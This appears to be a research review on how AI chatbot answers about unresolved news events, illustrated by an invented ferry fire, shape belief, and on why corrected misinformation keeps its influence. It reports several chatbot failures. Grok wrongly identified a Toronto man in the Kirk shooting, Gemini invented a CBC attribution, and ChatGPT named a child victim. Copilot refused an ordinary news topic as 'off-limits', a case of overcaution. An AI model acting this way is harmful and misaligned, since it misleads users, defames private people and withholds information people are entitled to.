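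Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting that showed how confident the AI was in parts of its answer. People saw either low-confidence passages in orange, or both those and high-confidence passages in green. Both versions reduced trust and willingness to share the answer. This could mean that any mention of confidence reminds people that the AI might be wrong, but the orange passages, which appeared in both versions, could also have lowered trust.

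### Scores, diagrams and coloured words

More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people more careful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using a method similar to that of the 2024 experiment. The AI was again right on four of them. Each person saw one of four displays, with 48 people in each group:

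- The plain answer, with no information about uncertainty.
- One uncertainty score for the whole answer, shown as a bar.
- A diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.
- The answer with its less certain words shaded red.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
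| Diagram of arguments | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | no clear change | no clear change | 64.8% |

The single score for the whole answer made people less confident in their own answers but didn't clearly change how often they agreed or checked. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more, possibly because the rest of the answer looks reliable when only a few words are red. For example, in "A battery on board overheated and started the fire", red shading on "overheated" might suggest that only the way the battery failed is in doubt.

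The diagram made people check less but did not make them agree more. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as an internal check instead of consulting outside sources. A diagram of the ferry fire could have the same effect if it showed two arguments for a battery theory and one against. It would look like the result of an investigation even if every argument came from the same few posts.

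However, the diagram group also saw arguments for and against the answer, which the other groups did not see in that form. Those arguments, rather than the level of detail about uncertainty, could have replaced the checking. The scores were often overconfident because the researchers had left them uncorrected to reflect current systems. No display clearly improved accuracy.

The first-person hedge in the 2024 experiment had the opposite effect on searching. "I'm not sure" gives no further information, so a person who wants to resolve the doubt has to look elsewhere, whereas a diagram gives them plenty to read on the page. The participants also differed. Villavicencio and colleagues recruited mostly graduates, many of whom already expected AI to make mistakes. Without any uncertainty display, their agreement was only 67%, compared with 81% in the earlier study, so there was less overreliance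 for warnings to correct.

### Helping people choose what to check

Long answers are also a problem because readers can't check every sentence. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that ranks the doubtful parts of an answer, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests how to check it. Eighteen people used it to check an AI-written biography, account of an event or scientific explanation. They checked a similar text with a simpler display that labelled each sentence's support as low, medium or high.

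Each person could make five checks per text. With the tool, they used an average of 0.13 of these on passages that contained no error, compared with 1.75 with the simpler display. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. They judged the passages correctly 72.5% of the time with the tool and 62.5% with the simpler display, but with only 18 people, this difference could be due to chance.

Thirteen participants also said the tool pointed out facts they would normally have assumed to be correct. But six worried that following its suggestions gave them a fragmented picture of the text. One said that if an error was in an unmarked sentence, there was "no way" they would verify it.

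A tool like this could usefully mark "A battery on board overheated" as worth checking. But checking in the experiment mostly meant looking at Wikipedia, and a reader who looks up the ferry fire there on the first morning may find the same rumour. The tool would need to detect when no source can settle a claim yet. It is also poorly suited to answer B, the list of known causes, which contains no false statement to mark and misleads by omission.

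### What people do in real conversations

People in experiments may be unusually alert because they know they are being studied. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 AI answers, each paired with the user's next message, from two public collections of conversations. In about three-quarters of the pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation.

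An AI model sorted the users' responses into three groups. Users *checked* an answer when they asked for evidence or confirmation, *challenged* it when they disputed it or offered a correction, and *accepted* it when they carried on without doing either. They checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers.

Users were slightly more likely to question hedged answers. After adjusting for topic, answer length, model and other differences, the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times as high when an answer contained a hedge. For example, if users checked 20 unhedged answers for every 100 they accepted, they would check 22 hedged answers per 100 accepted. The ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.04 times as high. When the AI declined to answer, the figures were 1.83 for checking and 2.09 for challenging, so users seem much more willing to dispute a refusal than a hedged answer.

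These are associations, and models may hedge more on questions that people would check anyway. The records also include only what users wrote to the chatbot, so someone who opened a news site without saying so would count as having accepted the answer. A small effect in these conversations is therefore compatible with the larger effect on web searches in the medical experiment.

Biswas and Lin also found that 31.9% of the answers mentioned research, reports, experts or some other authority, while only 1.33% contained a web address. The real gap is probably somewhat smaller, because the software that detected mentions of authority made mistakes and the saved conversations may have lost some links that users could see. Even so, many users read that "reports indicate" something without getting a link to a report. After a ferry fire, that phrase could refer to an official statement or to the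 posts about a battery.

### Why agreement is the wrong measure for an open question

Most of these experiments used questions with known answers, so researchers could count how often people agreed with a wrong one. Nobody could have done that on the first morning after the ferry fire, when the answers were not yet known. The medical questions also required a yes or a no, so participants could not say that the evidence was too weak to decide, even though that would be the best answer for an unresolved event.

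The policy questions in Li and Aral's experiment are closer to unresolved events, since experts still disagree about some of them. But the researchers measured trust in the text, which people can have for good or bad reasons. High trust would be a problem for answer A, which blames a battery, but justified for answer C.

Counting clicks and searches has a similar weakness. Another search may answer a medical question, but it may only find more rumours about the ferry, so stopping can be sensible in that case. None of these experiments measured whether people came to believe that an unresolved question had been settled.

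### An experiment with the three ferry answers

A researcher could measure that with an invented ferry fire. Participants would first read a short news report confirming the fire and two injuries, along with the invented record of ten past ferry fires, which would set the supported credences. The news report would not mention the investigation, because one of the things to test is whether an answer mentions it.

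The researcher would then randomly assign people to see answer A, B or C, or no AI answer. Afterwards, everyone would divide 100% among a battery, a fuel leak, arson and "something else", and say separately whether anyone had established the cause. Asking about "something else" could remind people of other causes. To test for this, the researcher could ask some people to write down what they thought had happened, in their own words, before showing them the list.

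To measure early stopping, the page would offer a next-day update and several further sources, including a statement from the investigators that they had no finding yet. A stop would count as premature only if the person opened none of the sources, declined the update and believed that someone had established the cause.

Extra versions could show which parts of the answers matter. One group could see answer A with "I'm not sure, but" in front of it. Another could see answer B with a final sentence saying that the cause may be something else. A third could see answer C without the three rumours, to test whether repeating them does harm even when the answer says no official has confirmed them.

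The experiment wouldn't have to be very large to detect a substantial change in belief. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (spread ÷ difference)²

If people's credences have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 98 people per group, or roughly 400 for the three answers and the group without AI. The 2024 medical experiment was about that size. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about four times as many people. Detecting a rise in premature stopping from 50% to 60% of readers would also take about four times as many, because each person provides only a yes or a no. The researcher should also repeat the test with other invented events, such as a power cut or a payment failure, in case people have unusually strong views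 about batteries.

A version with real news would be more realistic, since participants would already have seen the rumours, but it would be harder to run ethically. Showing people an answer like A within hours of a real fire could spread a false claim, and naming a suspect could harm someone. A safer design would show only accurate answers, such as B and C, about a real event and use A only for invented ones. There would be no agreed level of confidence that the evidence supports for a single real event, but the researcher could still compare how many readers of each answer wrongly thought that investigators had named a cause.

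## Why a first explanation survives its correction

Suppose people read on the first morning that a battery started the ferry fire, and two days after the fire investigators inspect the batteries and rule them out. Experiments with similar stories suggest that many of those readers would remember the correction and still reason as if a battery had started the fire. Psychologists call this *continued influence*.

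### A warehouse fire in thirteen messages

Most of the evidence comes from experiments using the warehouse fire story that Bush and colleagues used to compare denials. In the original experiment, Wilkes and Leatherbarrow (1988) found that people kept drawing conclusions from a claim even though they could recall that a later message had withdrawn it.

In *Memory and Discredited Information*, Johnson and Seifert (1992) used the story to test whether the timing of a correction matters. They gave 64 students the 13 messages in a booklet, one to a page, and told them not to turn back. Two of the three groups read the early claim about paint and gas in the closet, and later a correction in which a police investigator reported that the closet had been empty before the fire. One of these groups read the correction on the next page, and the other read it seven messages later. The third group read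 from the start that the closet was empty.

After a break, the students answered ten questions about facts in the messages and ten that required them to draw their own conclusions, such as "Why do you think the fire was particularly intense?" and "For what reason might an insurance claim be refused?" Neither question mentions paint or gas, so a student who brings them up is using the withdrawn claim. The researchers waited until the end to ask whether the students had noticed a correction.

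Both groups that had read about the paint and gas used the claim more than the third group did. The students who saw the correction on the next page used the claim as often as those who saw the correction much later. This rules out the explanation that people draw conclusions while they still believe a claim and later can't find and undo them all. The students who saw the correction immediately had almost no time to draw conclusions before it, so they must have used the claim after learning that the closet was empty.

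*I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true* (2023), by Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, closely repeated the best-known version of the experiment, Johnson and Seifert's from 1994, in French. The 44 participants divided ten points among four possible answers to each question instead of writing their own. Those who had read the claim and its correction again favoured the paint and gas more than those who had read neither.

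### How large the effect is

Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues conclude in their 2012 review of this research, *Misinformation and Its Correction*, that a retraction at most halves the number of references people make to the withdrawn claim, even when they remember the retraction. In some experiments, the retraction did not reduce them.

A correction that halves references to a claim can remove more than half of the claim's effect, because people who never read the claim also give a few answers that fit it. In the experiment by Bush and colleagues, the simple denial cut references by 47% but removed 56% of the claim's effect.

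These counts don't show how many people still believe the claim. *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) reports an experiment with 61 students, about 65% of whom referred to the paint or gas at least once without expressing doubt. When asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% blamed the paint or gas, even though some of the students had never read a correction.

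A reader of the ferry story might likewise say that nobody knows the cause but still advise a friend to avoid ferries with large batteries. A survey that asked only "What caused the fire?" would miss this.

### What another cause changes

Johnson and Seifert suspected that people kept using the paint and gas because these explained the fire. To test this, they told one group of students that the closet was empty and that a shop across the street sold oil paint and gas cylinders. In this group, 80% remembered what the shop sold, but the students averaged only 1.13 answers that fitted a fire caused by such materials. Students who read that the materials were in the closet averaged 3.88 such answers without a correction and 3.40 with one. So a claim seems to have much more influence when it explains the event than when it is only a remembered detail.

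In a second experiment, 81 students each read one of four versions. In two versions, the police found petrol-soaked rags in suspicious circumstances, which suggested arson. The table shows how many answers of each kind students gave on average.

| What the students read | Conclusions that fit paint and gas | Conclusions that fit arson | Direct mentions of paint or gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
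| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| The same correction, then signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson, no paint or gas | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The plain correction had almost no effect, although 95% of the students who read it could recall it. Adding another cause brought conclusions about paint and gas down to 2.60, close to the 2.10 of students who had never read the claim. (That figure is well above zero because the researchers also counted answers that blamed carelessness.)

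However, students who were given a new cause still mentioned the paint or gas about as often as the other students who had read about them. They seem to have changed their main explanation of the fire without removing the paint and gas from the story.

### Why people keep using the claim

These results suggest that people build a mental model of an event, in which each fact helps to explain the others. The paint and gas explain the toxic fumes, the explosions and the intense heat. If a correction removes the paint and gas, nothing explains those details, and people may prefer a complete story with a false part to a true story with a gap. Giving them another cause helps because it fills the gap.

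A second explanation is that people recall the false claim more easily than its correction. A question about explosions may bring gas cylinders to mind automatically, while recalling that the police withdrew the claim takes effort. Lewandowsky and colleagues describe the correction as a "negation tag" attached to the memory. People can lose the tag, especially when they are old or have a lot else to think about. Swire-Thompson (2022) cites an experiment in which people believed false claims less when they remembered the corrections.

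The 95% who recalled the correction did so when Johnson and Seifert asked them directly whether anything in the reports had been corrected. They could still have failed to think of it when answering an earlier question about explosions.

A third possibility is that some continued reliance is reasonable. Connor Desai, Pilditch and Madsen (2020), in *The rational continued influence of misinformation*, point out that a claim and its correction are two statements that contradict each other, and a reader has to decide how far to trust each. Suppose someone gives the battery a 20% chance. A port official then blames the battery, and the reader thinks the official would do this 60% of the time if it was the cause and 10% of the time if it wasn't. The next day the ferry company denies it. The reader expects such a denial 90% of the time if the battery was innocent, but also 30% of the time if it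 was to blame. In odds, the calculation is:

(0.2 / 0.8) × (0.6 / 0.1) × (0.3 / 0.9) = 0.5, or a probability of about 33%

The reader's credence rises from 20% to 60% after the claim, then falls to 33% after the denial. It is still higher than at the start, but the reader has made no mistake. If investigators had cleared the battery instead, and the reader thought they would wrongly clear it only 2% of the time, the credence would fall to about 3%.

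The probabilities for the second statement also have to take the first into account, because a company that denies a claim knows that someone has made it.

*Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation* (2019), by Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch, tested this idea with 101 people and four short news stories. The participants estimated how likely a reliable or unreliable source would be to make each statement. Calculations from their average estimates showed that some belief in the claim should survive the correction. The claim did continue to influence participants' answers about the stories, and they trusted the sources less after the contradiction. But when asked directly how probable the claimed cause was, they lowered their estimates further than the calculation justified. Very few individuals managed the full calculation themselves.

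So the argument is better as a standard for judging readers than as a description of how they think. Researchers need to know how much a reader trusts the correction before they call the leftover belief an error.

### An experiment that separates the explanations

*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Schaper and Bayen, 2026) tested whether the problem begins when people read a claim or only when they later recall it. The 435 participants read that a waterworks had shut down after dead fish appeared in the water. One source blamed a company for dumping toxic chemicals, and another later said there was no evidence against the company. Each source was either a journalist or a blogger.

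Half of the participants learned who the source was just before each statement. The rest learned it only after reading the statement and answering questions about what they thought was going on. Everyone knew both sources long before the final test.

When people knew the sources in advance, a journalist's accusation had more lasting influence than a blogger's, and a journalist's retraction removed more of the accusation's influence. The sources made no detectable difference when people learned them afterwards. People could still have used that information during the final test, so it should have had some effect if continued influence came only from problems with recall. The result suggests that people build the claim into their understanding of the event as they read.

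This finding also counts against the idea that readers weigh the statements rationally, because a rational reader would take a source's reliability into account whenever they learned of it. Hey and colleagues caution that people in the late group may have forgotten who the sources were, but think this unlikely.

Memory still seems to matter. Among participants who knew the sources in advance, their first understanding of the event predicted their final answers, even after the researchers controlled for participants' understanding after the retraction. The old version apparently remained in memory alongside the new one.

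In the experiment, people who didn't yet know the source of the accusation believed it about as much as people who knew it came from a journalist. If this also applies to chatbots, readers may trust an unsourced sentence about a battery as much as they would trust a reporter, and a later note that the claim came from an anonymous post may come too late. Meta AI's warning in the sixth paragraph of its reply about Ukrainian soldiers could have had this problem. But people in the experiment answered questions before they learned the source, which gave them more time to form a view than someone reading straight through a chatbot's answer would have.

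### When there is no true cause to offer

A false explanation of an unresolved event is especially hard to correct because the most effective remedy, another cause, may not be known yet. *But where's the evidence?* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2017) gives the example of flight MH370, whose disappearance nobody has explained. A news organisation that withdraws a false theory about that flight has no confirmed explanation to replace it.

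Inventing a replacement explanation would be worse than leaving the gap. In Johnson and Seifert's experiment, students who read about the petrol-soaked rags gave about three times as many answers that fitted arson, which was reasonable because the story contained evidence of it. A chatbot that withdrew the battery theory and suggested arson just to complete the story would replace one premature conclusion with another.

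A correction can also be hard to remember when it denies something that has no clear opposite. Lewandowsky and colleagues describe research on personality traits in which people told that someone was "not messy" rarely remembered the person as messy, presumably because they had stored the information as "tidy". People more often misremembered "not charismatic" as "charismatic", because it has no such opposite. Similarly, a reader could store "it was not arson" as "it was an accident", but "it was not a battery" has no opposite to store.

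A chatbot could instead explain how the rumour began. Bush and colleagues found that corrections worked slightly better when they did this, but larger experiments have not confirmed it. In *But where's the evidence?*, 312 people read the warehouse story as a series of tweets. Some read a plain correction, others read that an employee had mistaken soda and coffee cans for paint and gas, and others read that an employee had lied. All three corrections reduced references to the paint and gas by a similar amount, but none eliminated them.

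The story about the mistake helped in one way, because fewer people kept saying that the closet had held flammable materials. Soda and coffee accounted for the closet's contents, but they couldn't explain the fire.

In the first of two experiments in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) tested 365 people and again found no evidence that explaining the mistake or lie behind misinformation worked better than a plain correction. Explaining where a battery rumour came from may still be worthwhile, since it shows how little evidence there was, but readers probably still need the real cause.

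Readers of a correction also need to know whether someone has disproved a claim or only withdrawn it. If investigators rule out batteries, eight of the ten fires in the invented record remain relevant, so fuel leaks should get 37.5%, arson 12.5% and "something else" 50%. If the original poster deletes the post for lack of proof, batteries should return to the 20% that the record supports, not to zero. A reader who still gives them 60% is relying on the withdrawn post.

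### When the first claim has little support

In most of the experiments above, the story attributed the withdrawn claim to the police or another named source. Chatbots often write about rumours, so it matters whether people stop believing a claim more easily when it was first reported as unconfirmed.

*But where's the evidence?* examines a question fairly close to this one and finds that people continued to rely on false information even when the story contained little to support it. In the warehouse story, the police had only "reports" of paint and gas, but this mild hedge didn't stop the false information from continuing to influence people either.

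The waterworks experiment with bloggers is more encouraging. People believed the accusation less when it came from a doubtful source, and they still believed it less after the retraction. This suggests that a chatbot should put "an anonymous post claims" before the battery theory, so that readers know about the source before they read the claim. But the bloggers made firm accusations, while a chatbot would be calling the claim unconfirmed, so the result may not carry over. A direct test would tell some people "A battery caused the fire" and others "An unconfirmed post blames a battery", withdraw both claims, and compare what each group believed afterward.

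Events outside the laboratory suggest that tentative wording may not be enough. Lewandowsky and colleagues recall that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, news organisations corrected all their tentative reports of weapons of mass destruction. Years later, 20% to 30% of Americans believed that searchers had found such weapons. The US government had also insisted before the war that Iraq had them, so we can't attribute the belief to the tentative reports alone.

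### Warnings before people read

Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, tested two kinds of advance warning. A specific warning, which explained in detail how a claim can keep influencing people after it is withdrawn, reduced their later reliance on the withdrawn claim. A general reminder that people don't always check facts before publishing worked less well. Giving people another plausible cause along with the specific warning reduced reliance further but did not eliminate it.

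The general reminder is like a permanent line under every chatbot answer saying that AI can make mistakes. The specific warning would be closer to "Early explanations of accidents often turn out to be wrong, and people tend to keep believing them after a correction." A chatbot could limit this warning to answers about recent events, so that users don't learn to ignore it. The experiments suggest that it would still help only partly.

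More thorough preparation may work better. *Vaccination against misinformation* (2022) tested *inoculation*, in which people learn about misleading information before they meet it. Inoculation reduced their reliance on a withdrawn claim when the correction came from a highly credible source. An official investigator would probably qualify as highly credible, but a chatbot correcting its own earlier answer might not.

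### Two causes, one of them withdrawn

People don't keep relying on an explanation just because they read it first. In *He did it! She did it! No, she did not!*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2015) gave people two competing causes of an event and then retracted one. People relied more on the cause they had read about more recently. When both causes were equally recent, retracting the first worked as well as retracting the second.

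A premature explanation of the ferry fire may therefore last because it is the only one a person has for days, rather than because it arrived first. This favours answer C, which reports that investigators have named no cause and lists three unconfirmed theories. If investigators later rule out the battery, answer C's readers already have other possibilities in mind. But they could also put too much belief in arson, whose probability should rise only from 10% to 12.5%. Ecker and colleagues used two causes and no "something else" option, so their results don't show how readers would divide their belief after one cause on a longer list is ruled out.

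### When corrections work

A correction can sometimes undo the influence of a first explanation. In *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction* (2025), Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado told 200 Americans about a politician whom one prosecutor accused of taking a bribe and another later cleared. Belief in the bribe rose by about eight percentage points after the accusation and returned to roughly its starting level after the correction. This happened whether or not the politician belonged to the participant's party.

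The researchers asked people directly, three times, how likely the bribe was, so people may have noticed that they were supposed to update their answers. The accusation also changed their answers only a little, which left little for a correction to undo. Still, the experiment suggests that people can put a withdrawn claim aside when a question makes them think about it. Continued influence also depends on the story. In the 2022 study by Connor Desai and Reimers, it was much weaker in a second scenario, about a van crash, than in the warehouse fire scenario.

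*Did he or didn't he?* (2025) also notes that some studies find a retracted accusation has a lasting effect on how people see the accused, while others don't. One explanation is that the effect lasts only when the accusation fits what else people know about the person. If so, the harm to the retired Toronto banker whom Grok named after the Kirk shooting might depend on what else strangers had read about him.

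### People who asked too early

Participants in all these experiments saw the correction, but a chatbot user may never see one. Someone who asks about the ferry at eight in the morning gets a reply about a battery, and that reply doesn't change when investigators publish their findings. Someone who asks the following week may get the right answer. In Full Fact's tests, several models gave better answers once a fact check was online, but the reporters saw them only because they asked again.

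Lewandowsky and colleagues distinguish the difficulty of changing people's minds from the practical difficulty of reaching them. Their example is Listerine, a mouthwash whose advertisements falsely claimed for more than 50 years that it helped against colds. A US regulator ordered the company to correct the claim, and the company spent $10 million on a 16-month campaign. Belief in the claim fell, but 42% of Listerine users still thought the company promoted the mouthwash as a cold remedy.

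The mouthwash company didn't know who had seen its old advertisements, so it had to address the whole country. A chatbot company that has saved its conversations could search for replies that blamed a battery and notify the people who received them. There is some precedent for such notices. Laurent and colleagues mention that Facebook has introduced systems to notify users when they come across misleading information.

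A correction can spread the claim it corrects, which is a good reason to notify only the people who saw that claim. Laurent and colleagues describe experiments from 2019 in which some people read only the correction, which said that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had been empty. They referred to paint and gas as often as people who had also read the original claim. Telling every user that the ferry's battery was not to blame could therefore introduce many of them to the theory. When a false answer accused a person, the notice could leave out the name and say only that an earlier reply had named the wrong man.

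If an earlier answer blamed a battery, a useful notice would tell the reader what has changed and what is still unknown: "Investigators have ruled out the battery that an earlier answer blamed. They have not found the cause." The notice should also appear above the old answer, in case the reader reopens the conversation.

It isn't clear how quickly such a notice would need to arrive. In Johnson and Seifert's 1992 experiment, an immediate correction worked no better than a later one, but the later one came only a few pages further on in the same booklet. By the time a notice arrives a week later, the user may have repeated the battery story to friends or changed their travel plans. The company also can't notify someone who saw the answer only in a screenshot.

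## How an answer can report what is not yet known

Someone who asked a chatbot about the ferry on the first morning may never see a correction, so the original answer has to be accurate about what is still unknown. It can also be useful before anyone knows the cause, because it can report what officials have confirmed, mention that investigators are at work, and give a rough idea of what is likely based on past fires.

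Answer B, the list of known causes, uses almost none of this. A better version, with invented times and sources, might be:

> **D.** As of 8 a.m. on 3 March, nobody has established what caused the ferry fire. Marine accident investigators are examining the ferry and said at 7:15 a.m. that they had no finding yet. The coastguard has confirmed the fire and two injuries (statement, 6:40 a.m.). People online blame various causes without giving evidence that others could check. Of ten comparable fires in the national accident register, four had one-off causes, such as an electrical fault or a pan of oil in the galley. Fuel leaks caused three, batteries two and arson one. These past cases can't establish what caused this fire. The next thing to look for is an official finding on where the fire started.

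Answer D is much longer than B, but a voice assistant could read only its first two sentences aloud and still give the most important information.

### A time for each fact

Answer C gives its time as "8 a.m. today", which would mislead anyone who saw a screenshot the next day. Answer D includes the date. It also gives the time of each official statement, because a chatbot answering at 8 a.m. may be relying on a statement written hours earlier.

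The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide to the errors that broadcasters found in their study of chatbots, includes two answers that presented old information as current. In May 2025 ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, although the page it cited reported that he had died and that Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot relied on a BBC page from 2006 when it wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Readers would have spotted the problem if Copilot had put the page's date next to the claim.

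The experiments on AI answers didn't test whether readers notice or allow for the time given in an answer. But giving the time takes only a few words, and without it readers can't tell whether "nobody has established the cause" is still true.

### Separating facts from claims

Answer D states the fire and the two injuries without hedging. Cautious answers can create doubt about settled facts, as Grok did when it wrote that reports of Charlie Kirk's death "remain conflicting". An answer can avoid this by expressing uncertainty only about what is uncertain, which in the case of the fire is its cause.

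OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier edition of the company's rules for its models, similarly told them to avoid "false neutrality or excessive qualifications" on matters of opinion where there is no reasonable disagreement. For example, if a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the model should answer yes instead of calling the question complex.

An answer should also attribute each claim to whoever made it. The EBU toolkit describes an answer in which Copilot repeated the White House's explanation of its tariffs as fact, although several economists had rejected it. The source should come before the claim, because in the waterworks experiment people took a source's reliability into account only when they knew the source in advance.

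The attribution also has to be genuine. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked Gemini how the recent Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini gave a breakdown "according to CBC News", but none of its five links led to CBC. Invented references can raise trust as much as real ones, so a false attribution may do more harm than no attribution.

Answer D leaves out the rumours that answer C lists. Mentioning an accusation, even to deny it, can make it more believable, and this user asked only what caused the fire. But many people who ask will already have seen the posts about a battery and may want to know whether they are true. If someone asks about the battery, the chatbot should say that no official has confirmed it.

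### Saying that nobody knows

Answer D begins with the fact that nobody has established the cause, so even someone who reads only the first line will see it. It also mentions the investigators, so readers know whose statement could change the answer.

A chatbot should write that a question is open only if it has found evidence of this, such as the investigators' statement. In one of the EBU's examples, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian news site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the site, he had not. A chatbot would make the same mistake if it found no article mentioning arson and wrote that the ferry fire wasn't arson.

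Some people worry that leaving the cause out of an answer lets rumours spread, since readers may get an explanation from somebody less careful. This is a strong argument against refusing to answer. When the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Copilot about the Frosta case, in which a doctor was accused of abusing patients, Copilot called the subject "off-limits", although it was one of Norway's biggest news stories. The EBU counts such refusals as failures, and OpenAI's 2025 rules also told models never to avoid a topic solely because it is sensitive or controversial.

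Answer D avoids the same gap by giving readers several things they can use. Similarly, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends in its guidance for emergencies that officials tell people what is known, what is not known and what is being done to find out.

A survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines gives limited support for this advice. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that almost 35% said communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of that group, about 61% felt that important information was missing, including information about uncertainties and harms. But they were explaining their own attitudes afterwards, so the survey can't show that fuller information would have prevented the scepticism.

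### Giving "something else" enough weight

People tend to give too little weight to causes that a list leaves out. Answer D therefore includes a figure for the remaining causes, four fires out of ten, and puts them first because they are the largest group. It also names two of them, an electrical fault and a galley fire, which are plausible and easy to overlook. A far-fetched example, such as lightning, could make the group seem less likely.

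There is fairly strong evidence that people neglect unnamed causes, but less evidence for this remedy. Mechanics still underestimated "all other problems" when it was a branch on their diagram. A number might help more than a label, since readers wouldn't have to estimate how common the other causes are, but this is a guess that hasn't been tested.

If a chatbot can't find a record of comparable fires, it should probably leave out the list of possible causes. Without how often each cause occurs, the list adds little to "the cause is unknown" and could still make arson seem as likely as a fuel leak.

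### Leaving out names

Answer D names no private person, and it shouldn't, even if thousands of posts blamed the same crew member. After the Kirk shooting, people kept sharing the name and face of the man in Toronto whom Grok had wrongly identified. If a user asks whether a particular crew member started the fire, a chatbot can reply, without repeating the name, that investigators have not named anyone.

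Accuracy alone doesn't justify naming someone. ChatGPT named a young victim in a Norwegian trial, although the country's news outlets had generally withheld the name because of the victim's age. The EBU toolkit lists this as a breach of journalistic ethics. Perplexity named five of Vladimir Putin's children without giving a source, although CBC's reviewer noted that public information about his family consists of rumour and speculation.

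Once the police publicly name a suspect, the name is more than a rumour. An answer can then report it, attribute it to the police, and say whether prosecutors have charged the person or a court has convicted them.

### What finding would settle the matter

The last line of answer D helps readers recognise news that bears on the cause. Smoke from the lower deck fits almost every explanation, but knowing where the fire started would make some more likely than others.

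Suppose investigators report that the fire started in the engine room. The second column below gives an invented chance that each kind of fire would start there. Multiplying that chance by the kind's share of past fires, then scaling the results to add up to 100%, gives the new probability of each kind.

| Cause | Share of past fires | Chance of starting in the engine room | Probability after the finding |
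|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel leak | 30% | 90% | 64% |
| Something else | 40% | 30% | 29% |
| Battery | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Arson | 10% | 10% | 2% |

The finding would make a fuel leak much more likely without proving it. Readers who know what to look for may be less swayed by another photograph of smoke, and they have a reason to come back. No participant in the experiments on AI answers saw a line like this, so its effect on early stopping is unknown.

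### How accident investigators do it

Air accident investigators routinely publish facts before they name a cause. Annex 13 to the founding convention of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets the rules for these investigations, which are meant to prevent accidents rather than assign blame. The country leading an investigation should send out a preliminary report within 30 days. It should release the final report within a year if possible, and otherwise make an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident.

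The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which also investigates accidents at sea, works similarly. It publishes facts in its preliminary reports without concluding what caused the accident. The board decides on a "probable cause" at the end of the investigation, often one to two years after the accident.

Publishing only facts doesn't prevent premature conclusions. A month after the Air India crash, India's investigators reported that the fuel switches for both engines had moved to the cut-off position seconds after take-off. They also reported that one pilot had asked the other why he cut off the fuel, and that the other had denied doing so. Their preliminary report gave no cause, but some news coverage soon pointed to one of the pilots. The head of the NTSB called such coverage premature and speculative.

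A chatbot summarising a report like this could easily produce the same effect by picking out the most striking fact. It should also include the pilot's denial and say that the investigators had reached no conclusion.

### What AI companies ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules that support parts of answer D. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, as the company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One value, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

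According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update released that August had already clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". The word "unsupported" matters for unresolved events because it covers a premise, such as arson, that nobody has yet shown to be true or false.

Anthropic's rules for its chatbot, Claude, list being "calibrated" as a standard of honesty, as Mowshowitz notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. They also treat excessive caution as a failure. A summary, *Claude's Constitution*, quotes Anthropic as calling the risks of an unhelpful or overly cautious Claude "just as real" as those of a harmful or dishonest one. In the rules themselves, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic accepts that Claude's behaviour may not always match these ideals.

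A model can be confident in a widely copied rumour, so reporting the model's own uncertainty accurately isn't quite enough for an unresolved event. The EBU toolkit comes closer to what an answer to the ferry question needs, because it calls for the level of certainty "that is warranted about a particular statement". It also warns against causal claims that the evidence doesn't support. For example, Copilot implied, without giving evidence, that Musk had left his government post because of the reaction to the alleged salute.

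In an example from OpenAI's 2025 rules, a user who gets dizzy on standing up asks what is wrong. OpenAI rejects the reply "You have orthostatic hypotension", which is a sudden drop in blood pressure. It approves a reply that begins by stating that dizziness has many possible causes, explains orthostatic hypotension, lists other causes such as dehydration and medication, and advises when to see a doctor.

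The rejected reply resembles answer A about the ferry, and the approved one is closer to answer B. The approved approach works fairly well for dizziness, because the user's description is evidence about the cause and a doctor can examine the user. But a model that learned to answer news questions this way might list causes without checking what investigators had found.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the October edition similar in practice to the old one. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A good difficult example would be a question about the cause of a recent accident, when the search results contain rumours and there is no official finding.

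### What happens to trust when the news changes

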